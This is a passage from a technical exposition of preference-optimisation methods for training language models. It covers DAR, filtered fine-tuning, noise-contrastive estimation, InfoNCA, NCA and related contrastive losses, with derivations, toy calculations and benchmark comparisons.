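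( π₀(y|x) / πₜ(y|x) )^(β/(β+γ)) × exp( A(x,y) / (β+γ) ).

The exponential gives more weight to responses with higher rewards. The ratio in front reduces the weight of responses that are already more probable under the current policy than under the reference, which stops the exponential factors from accumulating without limit over successive rounds. With exact updates and fixed rewards, the policy converges to the usual target policy, π₀ exp(r/β) divided by its sum over responses, so the second penalty affects only how fast the policy gets there. For β = γ = 1, successive rounds multiply the reference probabilities by exp(r/2), exp(3r/4), exp(7r/8), approaching exp(r).

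In practice the algorithm doesn't require a value network. It samples K responses to a prompt, scores them and subtracts their average reward from each score to get the advantages. It then divides the advantages by their standard deviation in the batch, computes the weights, caps them and takes a gradient step.

On helpfulness, He and colleagues got the best results with β + γ = 0.05, a tenth of it from the reference penalty, and a cap of 20. For a batch with A, B, C and D once each, the standardised advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Dividing these by 0.05 and exponentiating gives weights of about 7,700 for C and more than 10¹¹ for D, so both are capped at 20, while A and B get almost nothing. At the start of training, when the ratio in front is 1, any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, so DAR works much like a filter that keeps everything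 above the average.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks, with a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family providing the rewards. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's responses with those of the reference model. The win rates, averaged over three runs and taken at each method's best checkpoint, were:

| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
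| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several samples | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| RLOO (online reinforcement learning) | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| DPO with fresh AI preferences | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |

DAR had the highest win rate on every task, but its margin over simple best-of-several filtering was negligible on summarisation and about one and a half points on harmlessness. The two methods differed more in the length of their summaries, which averaged 250 characters for DAR and 409 for best-of-several. This suggests that the reference penalty helped keep answers from growing longer. In a further test on general conversation, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the starting model, DAR scored 8.53 out of 10 and RLOO 8.50, a difference well within the error.

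In the same work, ten language models, from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more often when they scored each response separately than when they chose between the two. On summaries, Llama-3.1-405B agreed 79% of the time when scoring and 73% when choosing. The previous section's result on emotional responses was the opposite, so the better format for an AI judge probably depends on the task.

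### The objection to non-negative weights

Every weight in this section is zero or positive, so each response either adds a term that raises its own log-probability or adds nothing to the loss. A bad response loses probability only because other responses gain it and probabilities must add up to one. In the toy case, this lowers A's probability from 0.4 to 0.085. But a real model has far too many possible responses for the training data to cover, and nothing directs the decrease in probability towards the bad ones. After filtering, a response that failed the test has no effect on the loss, just like a response that was never sampled.

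Le Roux and colleagues also point out two practical drawbacks of training only on successful samples. On hard problems most samples fail, so most of the computation spent generating them is wasted. And without failures to learn from, the policy stays close to the distribution that produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. When they trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics using only its correct solutions, training was stable, but test accuracy was substantially lower than with a method that also used the incorrect ones. A later section covers how to use negative weights without destabilising training.

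*Agent Q* (2024) also reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text generation, particularly on reasoning. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher, and found that online reinforcement learning improved them much more than fine-tuning on successful conversations. But they ran only one round of generating and filtering, so their result is little evidence of what repeated rounds could achieve.

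The main reply to the objection is that repeated rounds correct the error. If a bad response gains probability by accident, it will appear more often in the next round's samples, receive little or no weight, and become less likely again. Štrupl and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, with linear weights, positive rewards and fresh samples in each round, the average reward never falls and the policy converges to an optimal one. For a single response to a single prompt, each round raises the average reward by the variance of the rewards divided by their mean. In the toy case, the average goes from 1.0 to 2.0, then 2.3, then 2.52, and after ten rounds D has 97% of the probability.

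However, the proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution exactly and that each update uses the full distribution of responses, not a finite sample. Neither assumption holds for a language model. The method also converges to the policy with the highest reward, with no penalty for leaving the reference, so the toy policy collapses onto D, which the regularised objective was meant to prevent. Generating fresh samples in every round also gives up much of the convenience of training on stored responses.

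Developers still use repeated filtering as a first stage. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, fine-tunes on verified successes in several rounds. To avoid drift, each round starts from the same base model and trains on all the successes collected so far. Its developers added a final stage of online reinforcement learning to get past the plateau reached in the filtered rounds.

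## Classifying which response came from the target policy: InfoNCA

Weighted likelihood can only raise the log-probability of a response, and the policy it fits depends on where the responses came from. Another way to find the target policy is to train a model to classify responses. Given several responses to a prompt, one drawn from the target policy π⋆ and the rest from the reference policy π₀, the model has to pick out the one from π⋆. A model that does this as well as possible has learned how π⋆ differs from π₀, which is enough to recover π⋆ because π₀ is known. Chen and colleagues turned this task into a loss for scored responses, called InfoNCA, which builds on a statistical technique older than large language models.

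### Learning a distribution by comparing it with noise

Many statistical models, like the formula for the target policy, define a distribution only up to a normalising constant Z. When there are too many outcomes to add up, Z can't be computed directly. Maximum likelihood can't fit Z along with the other parameters either, because shrinking the fitted Z raises the likelihood of every observation without limit.

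Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, found a way round the problem. They mix the data with artificial samples, called noise, from a distribution pₙ whose probabilities they can compute, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. With equal amounts of each, the ideal classifier's probability that an item u is real data is

p(u) / ( p(u) + pₙ(u) ),

where p is the distribution of the data. If this comes to 80%, the item is four times as likely under p as under pₙ, and multiplying pₙ(u) by four gives p(u). In noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), the classifier uses the unnormalised model, times a free constant, in place of p. Training fits the model and the constant together. The constant can't grow without limit, because the classifier would then mistake noise for data.

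*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that with unlimited data the only optimum is the true distribution. This optimum is normalised even though the procedure doesn't enforce normalisation. The proof requires the noise to have positive probability wherever the data does.

With finite data, the method is less precise than maximum likelihood. For a normalised model and noise that follows the same distribution as the data, its mean squared error is twice that of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data point and 1.1 times with ten. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that is easy to sample, has computable probabilities and resembles the data, since a classifier can tell very different noise from the data without learning much about the data. A reference policy is easy to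 sample and gives exact probabilities, and at moderate temperatures it resembles the target policy.

Language models complicate this because each prompt x has its own constant Z(x). *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) compares two ways of handling these constants. The binary version judges each item alone, as above, and is only guaranteed to work if Z(x) is the same for every x or the model is flexible enough to absorb the differences. An early neural language model (Mnih and Teh, 2012) in principle had a separate constant for each context, but its developers set them all to zero because that worked well.

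The ranking version trains the model to pick out one real item from among several noise items. All the items share the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Ma and Collins prove that the ranking version converges to the true distribution with any number of noise items, even one, provided that the model can represent that distribution. Importance sampling offers a weaker guarantee because estimating Z(x) from a few samples biases the likelihood gradient, and the bias disappears only as the number of samples grows.

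The ranking loss is now best known as InfoNCE, a name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), which used the loss to train networks on speech, images and text. The paper shows that, for any number of noise items, the ideal score for an item is proportional to its probability under the data distribution divided by its probability under the noise distribution.

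### Deriving the loss

InfoNCA applies the ranking version to K responses to one prompt. One position, chosen at random, holds a response from π⋆, and the others hold responses from π₀. If position i holds the response from π⋆, the probability of the whole set is

π⋆(yᵢ|x) × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ π₀(yⱼ|x) = [ π⋆(yᵢ|x) / π₀(yᵢ|x) ] × ∏ⱼ π₀(yⱼ|x).

The last product runs over all K responses and is therefore the same for every i. By Bayes' rule, the probability that yᵢ is the response from π⋆ is its ratio π⋆/π₀ divided by the sum of all K ratios. For a target policy with temperature α, each ratio equals exp(r/α)/Z(x). Z(x) cancels, which leaves

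pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α).

This function is called a softmax. (The main text of the paper prints this formula without α, which is correct only for α = 1. The appendix and the loss include it.)

The policy being trained supplies its own estimate of the same probability. Each response gets a score sᵢ = γ log( π(yᵢ|x) / π₀(yᵢ|x) ), where γ is a positive constant that Chen and colleagues call β. (It has nothing to do with the second penalty in DAR.) The policy's prediction is

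qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and the InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the labels and the predictions:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ.

The dataset doesn't need to contain a response from π⋆, which can't be sampled directly. An average over sets with one target response equals an average over sets of only reference responses, with each response weighted in proportion to π⋆/π₀. The rewards determine these ratios up to the factor Z(x), so the reward labels can be used instead of a sample from π⋆.

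The derivative of the loss with respect to sᵢ is qᵢ − pᵢ, so a gradient step raises a response's score when its label exceeds its prediction and lowers the score when the label is below the prediction. InfoNCA can therefore directly lower the score of a bad response, which methods that use only non-negative weights cannot do.

If the predictions match the labels in every set, then γ times the log-ratio equals r/α plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Dividing by γ gives

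log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = r(x,y)/(αγ) + constant,

which is the target policy at temperature β = αγ. Chen and colleagues state their theorem for a target at temperature α, which is right when γ = 1. Their experiments use a much smaller γ, so the corresponding target is much more concentrated.

The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the labels, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero only when one label is 1 and the rest are 0. They also write that the loss reaches zero at the optimum, but this is true only in that case. Otherwise, the KL divergence between the labels and the predictions reaches zero but the loss does not, so the training curve should level off above zero.

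### The four-response example

For a set that holds A, B, C and D once each, with α = γ = 1, the numbers are:

| Response | Reward | Label | Prediction at the start | Label minus prediction | Log-ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.032 | 0.25 | −0.218 | −1.55 |
| B | 1 | 0.087 | 0.25 | −0.163 | −0.55 |
| C | 2 | 0.237 | 0.25 | −0.013 | 0.45 |
| D | 3 | 0.644 | 0.25 | +0.394 | 1.45 |

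At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all the scores are zero and the loss is log 4 ≈ 1.386. The minimum loss is 0.948, the entropy of the labels. C's score hardly moves at first. If each response has its own free parameter, C's probability still rises from the first step, because A and B start with most of the probability and lose some of it.

The labels equal the normalised exponential weights in the previous section. Weighted likelihood on this set would give D a probability of 0.644, because it fits the policy's probabilities to the weights. InfoNCA fits log-ratios, so the result also depends on D's low probability under the reference policy, and D gets 0.427, its probability under the target policy.

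The product αγ determines the optimum, but a small α discards much of the information in the scores before training starts. Setting α = 0.1 and γ = 10 gives β = 1 again, with the same optimum, but the labels become 0.99995 for D, 0.00005 for C and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for B. Because B's label is so small, the loss hardly changes if B's log-ratio is far from its correct value, so in practice training will not recover the gap between B and C.

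### Why the source of the responses drops out

The derivation assumes that the responses come from the reference policy, whereas UltraFeedback's come from 17 other models. This mismatch doesn't change the optimum. Suppose that y and y′ appear together in some set and that the predictions match the labels there. The ratio of their predictions then equals the ratio of their labels, and taking logarithms gives

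log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x) ) = ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ) / (αγ).

If the data distribution gives every response a positive probability, every pair of responses appears together in some set, so the log-ratio minus r/(αγ) must be the same for all responses. Because the policy's probabilities add up to one, this constant is −log Z(x), and the policy is π⋆ at β = αγ. Beyond having full support, the data distribution affects only how much weight each set gets in the loss, which matters when the data is limited or the policy can't match all the labels at once.

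The exact derivation weights each response by exp(r/α)/Z(x), and Chen and colleagues replace the unknown Z(x) with the average of exp(r/α) over the K responses. By the same argument, the loss is still lowest when qᵢ = pᵢ, because the replacement only multiplies the loss for each set by a positive number. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger K helps by making the estimate of Z(x) more accurate, but any benefit must come from somewhere else, such as the extra comparisons for each prompt.

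Full support is a strong assumption for text, because a dataset has only a few responses per prompt. Suppose the toy data contained only C and D. The loss would then fix their odds at 1.36 to 1 in D's favour, as under the target policy, but not their total probability. A policy that gave 0.0042 to C, 0.0058 to D and a combined 0.99 to A and B would still minimise the loss.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi et al., 2025) fixes the corresponding gap in InfoNCE by adding an "anchor" class, which makes its density ratio estimates consistent. The anchor didn't improve results on later tasks in representation learning, so relative values seem to be enough there. They may not be enough for a policy, because all the training responses can lose probability together. NCA, covered in the next section, addresses this problem by judging each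 response separately.

### Is DPO a special case?

Chen and colleagues describe DPO as a special case of InfoNCA. With K = 2 and α close to zero, the label of the better response approaches 1 and the loss becomes

−log σ( s_w − s_l ),

where w is the better response and l the worse. This is the DPO loss, with γ in the place of DPO's β. However, αγ also approaches zero, so the corresponding target policy writes only the best response, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. In this limit InfoNCA matches DPO as developers apply it to sorted scores, but not the theory behind DPO, in which γ is the temperature of the target.

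A different correspondence is exact. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Averaging the DPO loss over their choices gives

−σ(r₁ − r₂) log σ(s₁ − s₂) − σ(r₂ − r₁) log σ(s₂ − s₁).

For two responses, the softmax labels at α = 1 are σ(r₁ − r₂) and σ(r₂ − r₁), so this is InfoNCA at K = 2 and α = 1. The optimum has temperature γ, as in DPO's derivation. D's label of 0.73 matches the share of people who chose D over C in the earlier example. InfoNCA with soft labels therefore does directly what DPO does on average when many people compare the same pair.

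The guessing game also gives the same probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one response comes from the target at β = 1, another comes from the reference, and the two are A and D. The probability that D came from the target and A from the reference is 0.427 × 0.4, or about 0.171. The probability of the reverse is 0.085 × 0.1, or about 0.0085. The odds are therefore about 20 to 1, or exp(3), which matches the Bradley–Terry model for a reward difference of 3.

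Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, also derive the DPO loss from the ranking form of NCE with one noise sample. They treat the preferred response as a draw from the target policy and the rejected one as noise for estimating the normalising constant. Ordinary preference data doesn't fit this description, since developers usually pick the highest-scoring response as the preferred one. If the preferred response were really sampled from the target policy, it would sometimes be the lower-scoring one, and these apparent mistakes would keep the optimal gap finite.

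### The UltraFeedback experiment

Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA on UltraFeedback, using all four responses to each prompt and GPT-4's overall scores on a scale of 0 to 10. They started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B (2023) and trained small adapter matrices for one pass over the data.

The ordinary DPO baseline pairs the best response with a random one of the other three. Two other baselines use all four responses. "DPO×3" pairs the best response with each of the others, and "DPO on all pairs" sums the loss over all six pairs. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of 10. AlpacaEval measures a win rate, with GPT-4 again as the judge. The last column appears to come from people comparing answers to the MT-Bench questions.

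| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO×3 | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA has the best results on both benchmarks judged by GPT-4. But GPT-4 also scored the training data, so a model that learned to match GPT-4's scoring more closely would do well whether or not people preferred its responses. Chen and colleagues chose these benchmarks to match how the rewards were assigned.

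The win rates against DPO give a slightly different result, with DPO×3 a little ahead of InfoNCA, at 58.1% to 56.9%. If people judged these comparisons, the win rates don't depend on GPT-4's judgement. All four win rates are consistent with a total of 160 comparisons, one for each turn of the 80 questions. If that is the total, DPO×3 and InfoNCA differ by two comparisons, and InfoNCA's lead over ordinary DPO is less than two standard errors.

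To see where the gain came from, Chen and colleagues kept the best response to each prompt and varied the number of others:

| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.59 | 7.63 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval (%) | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, MT-Bench | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.52 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval (%) | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

At K = 2, InfoNCA is almost level with DPO, as the theory predicts for hard labels. Of its 0.29-point advantage on MT-Bench, 0.25 points appear when the extra responses are added. This supports using every response, including the mediocre ones that the usual pairing discards.

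The experiment provides much less evidence about whether the size of the scores matters. The default settings were α = 0.01 and γ = 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 10, two responses that score 8 and 7.5 differ by 50 after division by α, so the better one's label is exp(50) times the other's. Except in ties, the labels are effectively 1 for the best response and 0 for the rest, so the loss contained almost no information about how much better the best response was. In a search over both constants, changing α from 0.01 to 3.33 affected the results less than changing γ did, which suggests that the size of the scores was not very important for these benchmarks.

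The settings also imply a temperature of αγ = 0.0001, at which a half-point difference in score would multiply the odds by exp(5,000). The trained InfoNCA policy stopped far short of that, with a KL divergence of only 0.47 from the starting model, compared with 0.53 for DPO. The learning rate and the single pass over the data seem to have limited the change much more than the temperature did. Chen and colleagues attribute InfoNCA's lead over the combined DPO losses to its guarantee of convergence to the target policy, but a run that ends so far from the target is weak evidence for that explanation.

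Removing the reference policy from InfoNCA's scores, so that they were γ log π instead of γ times the log-ratio, lowered its MT-Bench result to 4.65, well below the starting model's, and raised the KL divergence to 4.39. Adding an ordinary supervised term to the loss brought the MT-Bench result back up to 7.15.

Later experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues make the benefit of extra responses look less certain. They trained a supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B on Nectar, which has seven ranked responses per prompt, using the ranking loss with the top response as the positive. Going from one to three randomly chosen negatives raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.7% to 34.4% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 60.3% to 61.2%. Both gains are within the variation between training runs.

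Choosing the negatives more carefully helped more. MC-PO samples negatives in proportion to exp(s), so it tends to pick the responses whose probability under the policy is highest relative to the reference. With three such negatives, the win rates were 37.4% and 66.2%. Always choosing the negative with the lowest score gave poor and erratic results. NCA did worse than DPO in all six of the paper's comparisons, so its strong results on UltraFeedback may not carry over to other data.

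### Contrastive losses for verifiable rewards

Two methods from 2026 sample fresh responses to mathematics problems from the policy, score them with a verifier, and apply the ranking loss. The rewards are essentially right or wrong, so these methods test the comparison between responses but not the soft labels.

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, sample eight responses to each problem. Those with the highest reward form a positive set P and the others a negative set N. The method then maximises

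(1/|P|) Σ log [ exp(s_y) / ( exp(s_y) + Σ exp(s_y′) ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the responses y in P and the inner sum over the responses y′ in N. The score s uses a log-ratio as in InfoNCA, but relative to the policy that generated the responses rather than a fixed reference policy. It also has a margin, which forces the positives further ahead of the worst negatives. A KL penalty limits how far each round can move the policy. Because the comparison policy keeps changing, ReNCE doesn't converge to the usual target policy.

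Zhang and Stratos trained Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO, one of the baselines, weights each response by its standardised reward within the group. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4 |
| DPO with regularly refreshed responses | 57.8 |
| GRPO | 60.3 |
| DAPO | 61.8 |
| ReNCE | 63.0 |

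ReNCE's lead over DAPO is small next to the reported standard deviations, which average between 6.6 and 9.6 points. The lead also depends on how ReNCE selects problems. ReNCE trains only on problems where at least half of the responses get less than the top reward. When it instead excluded only the problems whose responses all had the same reward, its average fell to 58.9%, below both GRPO and DAPO. DAPO scored about the same with either rule. But ReNCE needed only 50 rounds of generation, compared with 80 for DAPO and 200 for GRPO.

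In another ablation, with the same selection of problems and no margin, ReNCE's loss reached 62.9% accuracy, while pairwise losses reached 60.2%, whether they used one random pair or all the pairs. A variant that also includes the other correct responses in each denominator reached 60.6%. This variant is the limit of InfoNCA as α approaches zero, with the label shared equally among the correct responses. It pushes a correct response down if its predicted probability exceeds its share, which keeps the log-ratios of the correct responses equal, as the target policy requires. ReNCE drops this constraint and only separates correct responses from incorrect ones. Its higher score suggests that enforcing the constraint may reduce accuracy on mathematics.

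*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) first analyses GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1. If the success rate is p, GRPO maximises √(p(1−p)) times the difference between the average scores of the correct and incorrect responses. Every correct response in a group therefore gets the same weight, even if the policy already strongly prefers it to all the incorrect ones. The paper's method, ConSPO, uses a ranking loss much like ReNCE's, so the weight depends on the current scores. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token divided by a temperature τ, with no reference policy.

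ConSPO had the highest average in every setting tested. The table shows four of the models, all trained on the same mathematics problems. The last column shows the best of several baselines, except for the 32B model, where GRPO was the only one.

| Starting model | GRPO (%) | ConSPO (%) | Best baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.0 | 44.4 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
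| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.2 | 63.0 | 60.2 |

The consistency across models is better evidence than any single margin, although the paper reports each method's best checkpoint, which inflates all of their results. In the 1.5B setting, replacing the ranking loss with a plain difference of scores lowered the average from 44.4% to 42.7%, the largest drop of any ablation.

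The paper's explanation is that the ranking loss concentrates on the wrong answers to which the policy assigns the highest probability. At the chosen τ = 10, this effect must be slight. Two wrong answers whose average per-token log-probabilities differ by 0.5, a large gap, get updates that differ by only about 5%. With such a flat softmax, the main change may be in how much weight each problem gets. In a group of eight responses, a problem with one correct response gets about 1.75 times the weight of a problem with seven, whereas GRPO weights the two equally.

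## Judging each response against the reference policy: NCA

Chen and colleagues introduced noise contrastive alignment (NCA) alongside InfoNCA to stop the training responses from all losing probability. NCA uses the binary form of noise-contrastive estimation, which evaluates each response separately.

### Why good responses lose probability

Suppose DPO trains on a winner w and a loser l, where each response's score s is again γ times its log-ratio. The loss depends only on s_w − s_l, so scores of 1.5 and −1.5 give the same loss as scores of −2 and −5. At γ = 0.1, a score of −2 means the winner is about 500 million times less likely than under the reference policy. The lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data. InfoNCA has the same problem with any number of responses, because its loss also depends only on the differences between scores.

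*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the winner's probability, and reports severe cases even with a single prompt and one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on test data as well as training data.

The loss permits the fall but doesn't explain what causes it. Part of the explanation is that all responses share the model's parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the winner's log-probability roughly in proportion to

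g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l.

If the two responses are similar and the loser's gradient is larger, the second product can exceed the first, and pushing down the loser's probability then lowers the winner's too. *DPO-Shift* identifies this similarity as an important factor. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the current policy predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. A good response will therefore become less likely if the policy already overrates it.

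*Unintentional Unalignment* notes that displacement isn't always a problem, because the probability may move to an even better response. But the training loss doesn't show whether it has. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show whether responses have improved, because a policy can shift every pair in the right direction without writing better responses.

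### A classifier for single responses

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a response y comes from the target policy π⋆ or the reference policy π₀. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the target is

π⋆(y|x) / ( π⋆(y|x) + π₀(y|x) ) = exp(r/α) / ( Z(x) + exp(r/α) ),

where α is the target's temperature. In the toy case at α = 1, this probability is 0.18 for A, 0.37 for B, 0.61 for C and 0.81 for D.

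With a single response, Z(x) no longer cancels as it did in InfoNCA, so the score has to absorb it. NCA writes the policy as π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(s(x,y)), with no separate constant. The score is then the log-ratio itself, the classifier's prediction is σ(s), and the correct score is

s⋆(x,y) = r(x,y)/α − log Z(x).

Adding a constant to every score would mean the probabilities no longer sum to one, so the absolute level of the scores now matters.

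The classifier's loss averages −log σ(s) over responses from the target and −log σ(−s) over responses from the reference. Importance weights turn the first average into one over reference samples:

L = −E₀[ ( exp(r/α)/Z(x) ) log σ(s) + log σ(−s) ].

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, this loss is lowest at the target policy. For a set of K responses, they estimate Z(x) by the average of exp(r/α) over the set. The weights then become InfoNCA's softmax labels pᵢ, and the loss is

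L = −Σᵢ [ pᵢ log σ(sᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−sᵢ) ].

The first term pushes every score up, more strongly for responses with higher rewards, and the second pushes every score down with equal weight. For a single set, the two balance when exp(sᵢ) = K pᵢ, so a response becomes more likely than under the reference policy if its label exceeds 1/K and less likely if its label is below 1/K. The best response in a set always has a label of at least 1/K, so its optimal score is never negative, which DPO and InfoNCA don't guarantee.

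For a preference pair, the labels are 1 and 0 and the loss becomes

L = −log σ(s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_l).

The loss is lowest when the winner's score is log 2, or about 0.69. The loser's score has no lower limit, but the gradient that lowers it shrinks as the score falls.

### The same first step, then different ones

The derivative of the loss with respect to sᵢ is qᵢ − pᵢ for InfoNCA, where qᵢ is the policy's softmax prediction, and σ(sᵢ)(pᵢ + 1/K) − pᵢ for NCA. At the start of training every score is zero, so qᵢ = 1/K and σ(sᵢ) = ½. NCA's derivative is then ½(1/K − pᵢ), half of InfoNCA's. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size, which removes this factor of two. If the first InfoNCA step lowers the probability of a good response because it resembles a bad one, the first NCA step does the same.

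The two methods separate only once the policy has moved. Suppose every score in the toy set falls by 1. InfoNCA's softmax doesn't change, so neither does its gradient. NCA's gradient now pulls the scores back up:

| Response | InfoNCA, before and after the fall | NCA at the start | NCA after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.218 | −0.109 | −0.044 |
| B | −0.163 | −0.081 | −0.004 |
| C | −0.013 | −0.007 | +0.106 |
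| D | +0.394 | +0.197 | +0.404 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | +0.462 |

(Positive numbers mean that a gradient step pushes the score up.)

The contrast is sharper for the pair with scores of −2 and −5. DPO pushes the winner up with a force of 0.05, because the gap between the scores is already wide, while NCA pushes it up with a force of 0.82. With scores of 1.5 and −1.5, DPO again pushes the winner up with a force of 0.05, but NCA pushes it down with a force of 0.23, because the winner's score is above log 2.

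Training curves fit this account. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) tracked the scores of preferred responses while training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. The scores rose at first and then declined steadily under DPO, but stayed positive throughout under NCA.

Because NCA's loss is a sum of separate terms, training code can also measure how much the model can still learn from each response. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, use this measure to select training pairs for mathematics, with NCA as the loss and Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They score each response by dividing the squared gradient of its term by the term's curvature, then train only on the pairs with the highest total scores, which tend to be those the model gets confidently wrong.

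### Two gaps in the guarantee

The proof that NCA recovers the target policy assumes that Z(x) is exact and that the score is the plain log-ratio. In practice, Chen and colleagues estimate Z(x) from K responses and multiply the log-ratio by γ. The calculations below use their loss but are not in their paper.

When γ = 1 and each set of K responses is drawn from the reference policy, a response appears in many sets with different other responses, so its label varies. The loss is lowest when exp(s) equals the average of K times the label over those sets. A label can't exceed 1, so no response can become more than K times as likely as it was under the reference policy. In the toy case, the target policy makes D 4.27 times as likely, so training with four responses per prompt can't reach the target, however long it runs.

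The policy that NCA fits has a simple description. It gives each response the probability of being chosen if we draw K responses from the reference policy and pick one at random using the softmax labels. For α = 1:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| NCA with K = 4 | 0.158 | 0.263 | 0.328 | 0.252 | 1.67 |
| Target, which InfoNCA reaches | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 |

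Lowering α helps only a little. As α approaches zero, NCA approximates drawing four responses and keeping the best, and D's probability reaches only 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.344. Using more responses per prompt reduces the error. InfoNCA avoids this error because a wrong estimate of Z(x) only rescales its loss for each set.

The source of the responses matters too. If every set holds A, B, C and D once each, the average of exp(r) is 7.80 instead of the correct 4.70. The optimal scores then imply probabilities that add up to only 0.60, and a real language model could put the remaining 0.40 on responses outside the dataset. C's probability would fall from 0.2 to 0.19, although the target policy raises it to 0.314.

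The multiplier γ causes a different problem. If γ times the log-ratio equals r/α − log Z(x), then

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) ( exp(r/α)/Z(x) )^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 these probabilities add up to one, but at other values they generally don't. In the toy case at α = 1, the total is 0.87 for γ = 2, 2.44 for γ = 0.5 and about 200,000 for γ = 0.1. A policy's probabilities must add up to one, so no policy can match these values and training reaches a compromise. With γ = 0.5 and the exact Z(x), the compromise gives D a probability of 0.585. The target policy gives D 0.427 at temperature α = 1 and 0.749 at αγ = 0.5, so NCA's solution matches neither.

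These gaps matter less for long text than for the toy case. The responses in a dataset hold a tiny share of the total probability, so they can all become more likely while unseen text becomes less likely. A small γ also raises the limit on how many times as likely a response can become, from K to K^(1/γ). For a pair at γ = 0.1, the winner can become about 1,000 times as likely. But with these settings, NCA keeps each training response's probability a certain distance from its probability under the reference policy and doesn't fit the target policy exactly.

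### Mathematics and coding

The strongest results for NCA come from UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues trained two models from 2023, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B, with DPO and with the pairwise form of NCA. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B DPO | 7B NCA | 8×7B before | 8×7B DPO | 8×7B NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
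| BBH (general reasoning) | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode (coding) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus (mathematics) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
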